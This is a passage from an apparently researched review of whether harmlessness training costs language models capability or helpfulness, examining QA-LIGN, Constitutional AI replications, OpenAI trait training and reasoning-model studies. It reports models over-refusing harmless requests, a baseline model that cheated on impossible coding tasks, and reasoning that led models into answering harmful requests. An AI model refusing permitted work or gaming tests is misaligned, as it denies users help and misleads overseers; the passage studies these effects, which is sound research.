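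The striking false refusal result is based on very few answers. Out of 200 prompts, QA-LIGN wrongly refused about one, the shorter DPO run about ten and the longer one about thirteen. The starting model, which had no harmlessness training, also refused about ten, so DPO barely increased false refusals. Surprisingly, QA-LIGN refused fewer prompts than the starting model, even though that model was trained to comply with almost anything.

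Part of the reason may be how the researchers counted engagement. They told the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to include any help, even if partial, hedged or full of warnings. QA-LIGN's published revisions often give this kind of help. For example, when asked for a program that secretly records keystrokes, the model lists legal risks and suggests authorised security testing. If it answered a harmless question in the same way, the judge could count that as engagement, while a user would probably see it as a refusal. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) similarly warns that refusal rates do not establish that the remaining answers are helpful.

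None of the methods lowered the reported capability scores. QA-LIGN's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, was 4.09 points above the starting model's, nearly 2 points above the shorter DPO run's, and within 0.15 points of the longer run's. GSM8K has about 1,300 problems, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance. Dineen and colleagues report comparable gains on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

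Training on harmful prompts improved arithmetic, perhaps because the fine-tuning that removed the model's refusals had damaged its other skills and both methods restored some of them. If so, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which have no such damage to repair. The longer DPO run gained about as much as QA-LIGN, so critique and revision weren't necessary for the gain.

### What was unmatched

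QA-LIGN and its DPO baseline shared a starting model and prompts, but almost everything else differed. The most important difference for helpfulness is that QA-LIGN's reward included it. Two of its three principles rewarded useful, clear or accurate answers, while the DPO pairs contained only harmful requests and never ranked a helpful answer above a needless refusal. DPO can learn from pairs with that ranking, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes them in its training data, with a helpful answer to a safe prompt preferred to an over-refusal.

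The DPO baseline also learned from Meta's assistant, which refused too much, declining about 15% of the 200 safe prompts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that how well DPO works depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers, so Meta's assistant was a poor choice of teacher for a test of false refusals. Still, the DPO models refused less than half as often as their teacher. QA-LIGN also learned partly from a model with standard instruction training, which wrote the revisions in its 500 starting examples.

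Those examples gave QA-LIGN extra training that DPO didn't get. After this stage alone, attacks on HarmBench succeeded about 81% of the time, slightly more than the 76% for the starting model, partly because the researchers counted any output without a revision as harmful. But the examples taught the model a format that it could then use to find better answers during reinforcement learning.

QA-LIGN also had the advantage of two attempts at every prompt, while DPO had one. To score harm, Dineen and colleagues cut off everything before the revision, so a harmful draft didn't count. That is fair if the developer hides drafts from users, but a user who could read the whole output might find dangerous instructions in the draft. The paper describes this cut only for the harm tests. If the refusal judge also read the drafts, QA-LIGN would have looked more cooperative than its final answers were.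 Either way, the DPO model should have had the chance to revise its answers too.

Comparing the methods at equal steps also leaves out a large difference in computation. Each QA-LIGN update used 16 prompts with five outputs each, and the judge answered 167 questions per output, for a total of 13,360 calls. Scoring drafts and revisions separately doubles that to 26,720 calls per update, or nearly 2.7 million over 100 updates. DPO made no judge calls during training. It learned from two existing answers per prompt, while QA-LIGN generated ten and scored them all. QA-LIGN's training took 8 to 12 hours on eight high-end GPUs, and most of that time was spent on the judge's questions.

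The longer DPO run took 800 steps, eight times as many as the shorter run, but processed only twice as many pairs because it used batches of four instead of 16. This difference in batch size may also have affected the results, since Dineen and colleagues remark that a smaller batch may make a DPO model safer but hurts its helpfulness on harmless prompts.

QA-LIGN also learned from its own answers, continually generating and scoring new ones, while DPO learned from a fixed set of answers produced elsewhere. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), carefully tuned RLHF that trains on a model's own new answers can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when exploring new answers helps. This difference alone, without the principles or revisions, could explain some of QA-LIGN's lead at equal training steps.

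QA-LIGN is still useful evidence that a model of this size can become much less harmful through critique and revision without losing accuracy on three benchmarks. But the experiment can't support the claim that critique and revision did this better than preference learning would have with the same information and computing power.

### A fair test

The closest studies from 2026 don't fill the gap. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compares versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm that QA-LIGN used, but none of them includes critique or revision. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the false refusal rate was 25.6% with the standard version and 0.4% with the paper's modified version. Safety errors fell from 16.1% to 6.3%, and reasoning accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.9%. If versions of one algorithm can differ this much, a badly tuned baseline could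 make almost any competing method look good.

A fair test of critique-and-revision training would need at least five models:

| Model | Who judges harm | Written principles | Training on revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Nobody | No | No |
| Standard RLHF | People | No | No |
| Plain AI feedback | A model | No | No |
| AI feedback with principles | A model | Yes | No |
| Full method | A model | Yes | Yes |

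Each model after the first two differs from the one above it in only one respect. The helpfulness-only model is the baseline for measuring any performance lost to harmlessness training. All five should start from the same model and train on the same human judgements of helpfulness. The four with harmlessness training should also train on the same harmful prompts, while the helpfulness-only model gets an equal amount of extra helpfulness training. The model that trains on revisions needs a further control, trained on an equal number of good, unrevised answers, because any improvement might otherwise come from the additional examples.

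Researchers can't equalise every condition when they compare training methods. A method that generates ten answers per prompt uses more computing power than one that processes two existing answers, even if the prompts are the same. It is therefore sensible to run the comparison twice, once with equal prompts and once with equal total computation, including judge calls. Each method also needs its own tuning and several repeated runs.

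Beating a standard preference-learning baseline shows little if the baseline training hardly changed the model's behaviour. This happened with one DPO run in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a project on a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The run reached near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

The evaluation should give all models the same output length limit and the same opportunity to revise, and it should show judges exactly what a user would see. Judges should rate harm, refusal and answer quality separately, so that an evasive reply doesn't count against a model twice. The judge that supplied the reward in training shouldn't also evaluate the models. Researchers should test several snapshots of each model so they can compare helpfulness at equal harmlessness.

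The tests must also come from more than one source. Zhang (2026), in *C-Instrument*, trained a classifier to block harmful requests and reduced its false alarm rate on XSTest from 22.4% to 12.8%. The share of harmful requests it missed barely changed on XSTest, from 2.5% to 3.0%, but rose from 26.7% to 32.8% on a separate set of disguised attacks. The classifier had largely become more permissive, which would not have been visible from XSTest alone.

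Average attack success rates can hide failures too. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) therefore also reports the share of harmful behaviours that at least one of several attempts produces. A fair test should report both figures and use the same number of attempts against every model.

Finally, the test has to be large enough. Suppose one model falsely refuses 5% of safe requests and another 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 1,500 prompts per model. Capability losses can be even harder to detect. If training lowers accuracy by 1 percentage point, and only one of the two models is right on 5% of questions, detecting the loss as reliably takes about 3,900 questions, three times as many as the GSM8K test set has. A smaller test will often find no significant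 difference even when there is a real loss. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss they would tolerate, and claim "no loss" only if the margin of error rules out anything larger.

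## Whether the cost shrinks as models grow

Many of the experiments described so far used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are smaller than the assistants most people use. If harmlessness training makes only small models less capable, those experiments make its effect on usefulness look worse than it is in practice. Bai and colleagues warned of this in April 2022, after they gave models of many sizes the same training and found that only the small ones lost skill.

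### The pattern in 2021 and 2022

The first hint that the cost shrinks as models grow came from Askell and colleagues, who tested an alignment prompt on models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. They gave two sets of programming problems, with and without the prompt, to versions of the models that had extra training on code. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the 13-billion and 52-billion models did noticeably better.

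The researchers presumed that the long prompt confused the small models. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so those models still had their programming skill. The result is therefore weak evidence about training, which does change the parameters. The pattern also didn't hold on a third test, LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered LAMBADA scores slightly, and model size made no significant difference. The same was true when the researchers trained the prompt's effect into the models.

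Bai and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, then averaged their accuracy over seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language. When the models saw only the question, RLHF lowered the small models' scores and raised the scores of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues called the small models' losses "severe" and the large models' gains an "alignment bonus".

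The gain most likely came from RLHF teaching the large models to better understand questions asked without solved examples, and probably not from new knowledge. Solved examples show a model what kind of answer the test requires, and the gain disappeared once the models were given them. Understanding questions better is useful, but it won't help a model that hasn't learned the answer. The same explanation fits another of the 2022 results, in which RLHF improved the programming scores of models that had already had extra training on code.

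A bigger problem is that these results don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues compared each RLHF model with the pretrained model of the same size, not with a model trained only for helpfulness. InstructGPT lost benchmark accuracy without any harmlessness training, so the small models' losses may have come from preference learning in general.

They also found that larger preference models were better at judging helpfulness and harmlessness at the same time, and were much less sensitive to the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness data in training. Size eased the conflict between the two goals in the preference models but didn't remove it from the assistants, since even Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models gave overblown replies.

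### A replication on Llama 3-8B

*Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) replicates Constitutional AI on a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's. It started with the pretrained Llama 3-8B, fine-tuned on a public set of instructions with answers from GPT-4. The model rewrote its answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's collection and was fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rewritten answers. GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two answers to each prompt, and the model was trained with DPO on roughly 5,000 of those choices.

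On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 71% to 42%. (This result appears under MT-Bench in the abstract but under HEx-PHI in the paper's table.) MT-Bench, which measured helpfulness, consists of two-part conversations in which the second request builds on the first. A judge scores each answer out of 10.

| MT-Bench score | Before Constitutional AI | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
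| First turn | 6.84 | 6.63 | 3% |
| Second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 | 19% |
| Average | 6.05 | 5.46 | 10% |

The paper explains the loss by saying that the model may decline to answer certain toxic questions. But MT-Bench's 80 conversations cover writing, role-play, reasoning, mathematics, coding, extracting information from text, science and the humanities, not toxic questions. A model could lose points there by refusing *harmless* requests, but the paper doesn't count refusals. Refusals of toxic questions also wouldn't explain why scores fell so much more on the second turn than on the first.

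With 80 questions, the first-turn loss of 0.2 points could easily be chance. If scores typically vary by about 2.5 points from one question to another, the gap between two models is uncertain by roughly 0.8 points either way. The second-turn loss of 1.0 points is larger than that and is probably real.

Repetition is a better explanation. The trained model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly thanking the user for using the chatbot and wishing them a great day. The paper concludes that the model learned to repeat itself from its training data, where many of the rewritten answers contained repeated emojis. In a two-part conversation, the first answer is part of the model's input when it writes the second, so a repetitive ending to the first could easily make the second worse.

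The lack of helpfulness data is another plausible cause. Both stages of Llama 3-8B's Constitutional AI training used only harmful prompts, so the training never rewarded it for answering ordinary requests well. Anthropic's original mixture included many ordinary requests. Anthropic's researchers later saw a 175-billion-parameter model become steadily less useful when its preference model had no helpfulness data.

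Training one model without the emojis and another with ordinary requests mixed in would have helped to separate these causes. The paper leaves removing the emojis to future work. It also suggests that self-improvement is an "emergent property" that appears only in larger models, but an experiment on one model size can't establish that. The paper suggests that Anthropic's 52-billion model avoided the problem because of its greater capacity, but that model learned from different revisions, which may not have contained emojis. Anthropic's large models also picked up stock endings when it trained them for too long.

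### When a small model criticises itself

Noisy revisions are still a problem for small models, because a model that can't recognise harm will write bad training data for itself. Of the four models that Chacón Menke and Tan tested, the two Llama-based models corrected themselves far better than Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which often missed the harm. Some critiques even suggested improvements to a harmful answer.

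The best of the four models was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason step by step from the outputs of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. After revision, it had no harmful answers left in several of the six harm categories, and its results were more consistent than those of the ordinary Llama 3.1.

Knowledge of what is harmful doesn't explain the ranking. The researchers disabled the models' refusals, then gave the models multiple-choice questions about illegal activities. Llama 3.1 got 84% right, Qwen-2.5 82% and Gemma-2 81%. The reasoning model, which was the best at correcting itself, scored lowest, at 77%. Qwen-2.5 could pick out harmful situations in this format, yet it almost always answered "no" when asked directly whether a situation was wrong. Chacón Menke and Tan suggest that the models have the necessary knowledge but differ in how well they apply it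 to an open-ended critique, and that better prompts might help.

Disabling refusals had also damaged the weaker critics more. Qwen-2.5 lost 9 points on a short test of school mathematics, while Llama 3.1 lost almost nothing. An intact Qwen-2.5 might therefore have criticised itself better. The models all had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain why they differed this much.

Chacón Menke and Tan didn't train on these revisions, so their study doesn't measure whether a model loses performance as a result. It could, because a developer who fine-tuned Gemma-2 or Qwen-2.5 on them would be teaching the model some harmful answers as corrected ones. *Constitution or Collapse?* proposes having a more advanced model check the revisions, which could catch such answers. Yang and colleagues similarly found that preference labels worked much better when they came from a larger judge.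 The teacher's size may therefore matter most, and a developer can increase it without enlarging the model being trained.

### Beneficial traits at OpenAI

OpenAI has good recent evidence that training a model to behave well needn't lower its capability. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, avoiding unnecessary risk and staying open to correction. The conversations cover 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, and each has its own criteria for a good answer.

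The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations. They compared the result with a baseline that had the same starting model and the same amount of computing power but only the standard mixture. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and related behaviour, and significantly worse on three. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It also did at least as well on every test of skill:

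| Test | Baseline | With trait training | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

Given these intervals, a loss of more than a few points is unlikely on any of the four. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues, offers much weaker evidence because it reports no capability scores.

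It is odd that a model given less of the ordinary training should be better at software engineering. One possible reason is that the baseline had learned to cheat. In a related run, OpenAI trained a model on beneficial behaviour in health conversations only, and the model scored 40% for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, against 14% for the baseline. A model that habitually satisfies the visible test instead of fixing the program could well score lower on real engineering tasks. The gains could also be partly luck, since two reinforcement learning runs can differ by a few points by chance, and the error bars in the paper's graphs show variation between samples, not between repeated runs.

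The new model was slightly less helpful. Its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, though Jagadeesh and colleagues don't report how many of the extra refusals were justified. On the safety tests, the rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, which may be appropriate when so many of the requests are risky. Refusals don't explain the improvement in behaviour, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at questions that both models had answered.

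Some of the changes in the answers are also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who is coming off a benzodiazepine (a sedative) says they don't need a doctor and asks for some calming films. The baseline recommends five. The new model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, and then suggests films in case the user is already on a supervised plan. Most doctors would probably prefer the new model's reply, though the baseline's is what the user asked for. None of the four skill tests would measure this difference.

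The experiment doesn't isolate harmlessness, because many of the traits concern honesty or good planning. The paper also doesn't describe the baseline as free of harmlessness training, so the results show the effect of adding this data, not the total loss of usefulness from making a model harmless.

### Claude as the safety researcher

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents built on Claude did the research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how the agents read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it and tried to beat their earlier safety scores. In the main experiment, the agents worked on one of ten failings at a time, such as deception or compliance with disguised harmful requests, in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

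A method counted only if it passed three capability checks: 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows exact instructions. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude found fixes for all ten failings "without degrading capabilities".

In the full report, IFEval scores fell for all ten winning methods. Five of them, including the method for disguised harmful requests, lost between 9.5 and 12 points. MMLU scores were level or higher for eight of the ten, and GSM8K scores were level or higher for seven, although one method lost 10 points on GSM8K.

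All ten passed because the check was lenient. A method failed only if the 95% interval around its score lay entirely below the interval around the original model's score. With 200 prompts, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. For two equally uncertain scores, an ordinary significance test requires a drop only about 70% as large, or 8 to 9 points, and the five largest losses would probably be significant by that test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

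Those losses probably fell just short of the limit because the agents' score rewarded safety and gave no credit for keeping more capability than the check required. About 63% of the methods they proposed did include some protection for general skills, such as a drift penalty or a supply of ordinary instructions.

Chen and colleagues also ran the agents for a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. This time the agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the safety score came from Petri, an open-source tool that holds simulated adversarial conversations with a model. The researchers added a check to reject any method that made the model refuse too much in those conversations.

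| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Rejected by any check | 73 | 90 |
| Rejected at least partly for over-refusal | 69 | 84 |
| Best safety score among accepted models | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best safety score among rejected models | 48.0 | 54.4 |

A score of 20 roughly means that the model moved a fifth of the way to perfect behaviour on all ten measures. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted model closed 9% of the gap to perfect behaviour on the measure of giving real help with harm, while the best rejected one closed 43%. Every rejected model that outscored the best accepted model failed the over-refusal check. On Qwen2.5-72B, the four highest scorers also became worse at school mathematics.

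The conflict remained at 72 billion parameters, and under the strict check it caused a loss of safety instead of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues say a better method might avoid this, and a week of searching doesn't prove that none exists. The higher accepted score on Qwen2.5-72B isn't evidence that size helps, because the two models come from different families and each score is relative to that model's own starting point.

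The last test used a production-grade model. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, they tried more than 50 datasets. Training on the best one, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8.

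The researchers again rejected data that increased over-refusal. But they give no scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding or instruction following after this training, so the project's most realistic test has the least evidence about capability. Anthropic concedes that the accepted methods may have degraded skills that nobody measured. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model might well go through next.

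### Good examples in pretraining

Developers can also try to influence behaviour before a model becomes an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the text. On questions with a good and a bad option, the pretrained model's rate of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%.

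One version had the extra documents throughout pretraining, another only in roughly the last tenth, and a third in a short additional stage at the end. The researchers then gave every version the same instruction training and DPO, and tested them on seven benchmarks.

| Accuracy | No extra documents | Throughout | Last tenth | Short final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 53% | 51% | 47% | 47% |
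| ARC-Easy, school science | 85% | 74% | 83% | 83% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 66% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 35% | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| IFEval, exact instructions | 62% | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Average of all seven | 49% | 45% | 47% | 47% |

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax and describe MMLU scores as largely consistent, which is generous given that MMLU fell by 6 points in two of the three versions. The version with documents throughout also lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. Some of these losses may not be due to the documents' content, because adding them throughout pretraining also changed the order of the other text. Each run was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't measure how much scores vary by chance.

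In a recent study by Tice and colleagues, the bad actions in the questions were things like deception and seeking power, not help with a user's crime. None of the seven benchmarks measures coding, false refusals or how well the model serves a user in conversation. They also provide little evidence about large models and leave the effect of size to future work.

### Size, or what comes with it

The evidence that size itself reduces the loss of usefulness comes mainly from Anthropic's 2022 experiment, which applied one method to models of different sizes. Such an effect would have a sensible mechanism. Bai and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were much less prone to forget old skills when they learned new ones, and Young's theory predicts less accidental overlap between skills in wider networks.

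The newer results don't isolate the effect of model size, since large models also come with better data and more careful engineering. In OpenAI's experiment, 95% of the reinforcement learning was still the standard mixture, so training continued to cover the model's other skills. The Llama 3-8B replication included no ordinary tasks in its harmlessness training. Because the training data differed, the gap between the two results can't be attributed to parameter count alone.

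The exceptions to this pattern also suggest that the training data matters. Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model became less useful when trained without helpfulness data, while models as small as Qwen2.5-7B lost little capability under Niu and colleagues' method. Size may reduce the damage from a careless data mixture but doesn't prevent it, and a careful method can protect a small model fairly well.

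These results concern capability, and there is much less evidence that larger models avoid the loss of helpfulness. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models still gave evasive replies. At 72 billion parameters, the highest safety scores came with over-refusal. OpenAI's trait training nearly doubled a refusal rate that had been low. A bigger model may be better at telling a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous, but it will still refuse too much if its training rewards that.

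To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from one family, with and without harmlessness data, and keep the share of ordinary tasks the same at every size. If size helps, the gap in usefulness between the two versions should narrow as the models grow. If the share of ordinary tasks matters more, changing it should affect the gap more than changing the model's size does.

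## Whether harmlessness training weakens reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem it may try one approach, notice a mistake, write "wait" and start again. Developers build such models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers or, with less compute, by fine-tuning an ordinary model on another model's worked solutions. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model. On 100 problems that it solved at most half the time, its responses averaged about 13,000 tokens and 182 uses of words like "wait", "maybe" and "check".

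A typical refusal contains a line or two of reasoning and an apology. Fine-tuning a model on a thousand refusals makes it more likely to end its reasoning early, and the supervised loss doesn't limit that change to harmful prompts. The same parameters affect how long the model works on an algebra problem, so it could retain its algebra skills and still stop before reaching the answer.

### The "Safety Tax" experiments

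Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested whether harmlessness training weakens reasoning in three open models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Other developers had made all three by training a Qwen model to reason. Huang and colleagues then added a final stage of harmlessness training, fine-tuning every parameter in five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers.

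They did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, every answer has the same short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The answers in SafeChain came from a larger DeepSeek model and contain long reasoning about the request. To measure harm, the researchers asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1:

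| Model | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | GPQA, graduate science | MATH500, mathematics | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 + DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 + SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

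Training on DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the model's harmful answers but halved its accuracy, a drop of 31 points. The model then scored lower on all three tests than the Qwen model that had never had reasoning training. Training on SafeChain, with the same model, number of examples and training settings, lowered accuracy by 7 points, but it only halved the number of harmful answers.

For the other two models, the researchers report only GPQA accuracy. DirectRefusal lowered it by about 15 points on each. SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points without making it safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. With SafeChain, the DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, or two of GPQA's 198 questions, and its share of harmful answers fell modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%. A closely related model wrote SafeChain's text, and Huang and colleagues guessed that training text does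 less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself.

The harm score should be interpreted with some caution. The paper's example of a harmful question is how to say the f-word in Spanish, and refusing to answer that prevents little harm. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models also refused harmless requests.

### Why the order of training matters

The first two rows of the table also show that reasoning training weakened harmlessness, raising the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), models trained on harmless mathematics or code can produce reasoning that leads them to answer harmful requests instead of refusing. A small amount of training on safety reasoning corrected this and preserved the models' reasoning skills.

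Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar pattern without changing any parameters, by switching the thinking mode of Qwen3 models on and off. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

So a model trained for harmlessness first may become less harmless during reasoning training, while training it for harmlessness last may weaken its reasoning. Developers could train for both at once, but *Safety Tax* didn't test this.

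### Rewriting refusals in the model's own words

Huang, who led the 2025 experiments, is the second author of *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which develops the earlier guess about familiar text. The paper's explanation is *distribution shift*: the safety data comes from other models or from people, so fine-tuning on it pulls the model away from its own way of writing and damages its reasoning.

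The supervised loss makes it plausible that harmlessness training weakens reasoning. A token to which the model already gives a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, while one at 1% has a loss of 4.6. Unfamiliar text therefore changes the parameters more, even when only the phrasing is unfamiliar and has nothing to do with safety.

The method, distribution-grounded refinement, rewrites an existing safety dataset before training:

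1. Show the model the working from one example and ask it to express that reasoning in its own words.
2. Separately, ask it to express the final answer naturally.
3. Throw out any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, and keep the original text in its place.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result in the ordinary way.

Xie and colleagues tested harmlessness training on s1.1-7B with three safety datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

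| Dataset | Accuracy, original text | Accuracy, rewritten text | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

The paper reports the first result as an improvement of "+30.2%", meaning 30.2 percentage points (from 18.5% to 48.7%), which is a relative gain of 163%. The rewritten data still left the model 9 points below where it started, and on STAR-1, the dataset that had done the least damage, rewriting recovered only a fifth of the loss. The benefit isn't limited to small models, since a 32-billion-parameter version of s1.1 fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal text but only to 60.1% with the rewritten text.

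The best evidence for the explanation comes from a test in which Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that was rewritten. As they raised that share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. In a separate series, they increased the number of unrewritten examples to 600, and accuracy ended at 16.4%. Both series seem to include the same condition, 600 unrewritten examples, but the results differ by 13 points. Single runs may therefore be rather noisy, though the 37-point gain from rewriting is much larger than that difference.

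Their measurements of the shift itself are less convincing. They compared each trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the original model's, and found that accuracy fell as the answers became less alike. But a model that starts failing at mathematics will give different answers, so the correlation would appear whatever caused the failure.

It is also unclear how much skill these models lost. Xie and colleagues noticed that the models kept repeating phrases from the safety data, such as "I should not answer this question", and used this to explain why their mathematics answers shared so little wording with the original model's. If a model refuses to solve an equation, the benchmark records a reasoning failure, though a user would call it a false refusal. Missing answers may also have lowered the scores on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score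 about 10%, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT text scored 4.3%. A score that far below chance suggests that many responses contained no usable answer, perhaps because the model refused or ran out of its 5,000 tokens.

Teaching the model to refuse took very little training. Ten examples from DirectRefusal raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model could already identify harmful requests and that training mainly activated this ability. But the resulting refusals were crude. The models trained this way answered only 30% to 52% of the safe prompts in XSTest, while the untrained model had answered all of them.

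### Limiting how much the model changes

The same refusals do far less damage when developers restrict the training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used DirectRefusal without rewriting a word of it. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes each of the model's parameter matrices $W$ and learns a small correction. Leaving out a scaling constant, the new matrix is

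$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. At the smallest setting, rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers, but its rank-1 correction has only 8,192 to adjust.

On three DeepSeek distillations with 7 to 14 billion parameters, rank-1 training made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level. Some scores dropped slightly, for example on competition mathematics for the 8-billion-parameter model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusing takes a simple change, while full fine-tuning also makes many unnecessary ones. This fits the geometric view of harmlessness and skill as overlapping directions. Their result shows that unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to ruin a model's reasoning.

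Other LoRA results are less encouraging. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped by about 20% after LoRA training on SafeChain, even with extra reasoning problems mixed in. In *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), LoRA training on DirectRefusal lowered the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation from 67.7% to 62.9%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 76.1% to 78.0%.

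The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, may matter too. The *Safety Tax* experiments and the rewriting experiments both used a rate of 0.00005, which is high for a thousand short examples repeated five times. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* used a fifth of that and still updated every parameter. At that lower rate, training on SafeChain left Qwen3-8B's accuracy unchanged at about 84%. The models and tests were different, so this doesn't prove that the learning rate explains the gap, but it is a reason not to treat a 31-point loss as typical of harmlessness training.

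### Safety data that the model writes itself

*ThinkSafe* trains a model only on its own responses. The model receives each harmful prompt with an added instruction to refuse, writes its reasoning and refusal, and then trains on them without the instruction. It also trains on its answers to harmless prompts, and a separate safety model filters both sets. On Qwen3-4B, harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

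Lee and colleagues also swapped the data between two models of similar size from different families. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when trained on text from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. This supports the distribution-shift account, but the DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner of the two, so Qwen3 may instead have copied its worse reasoning.
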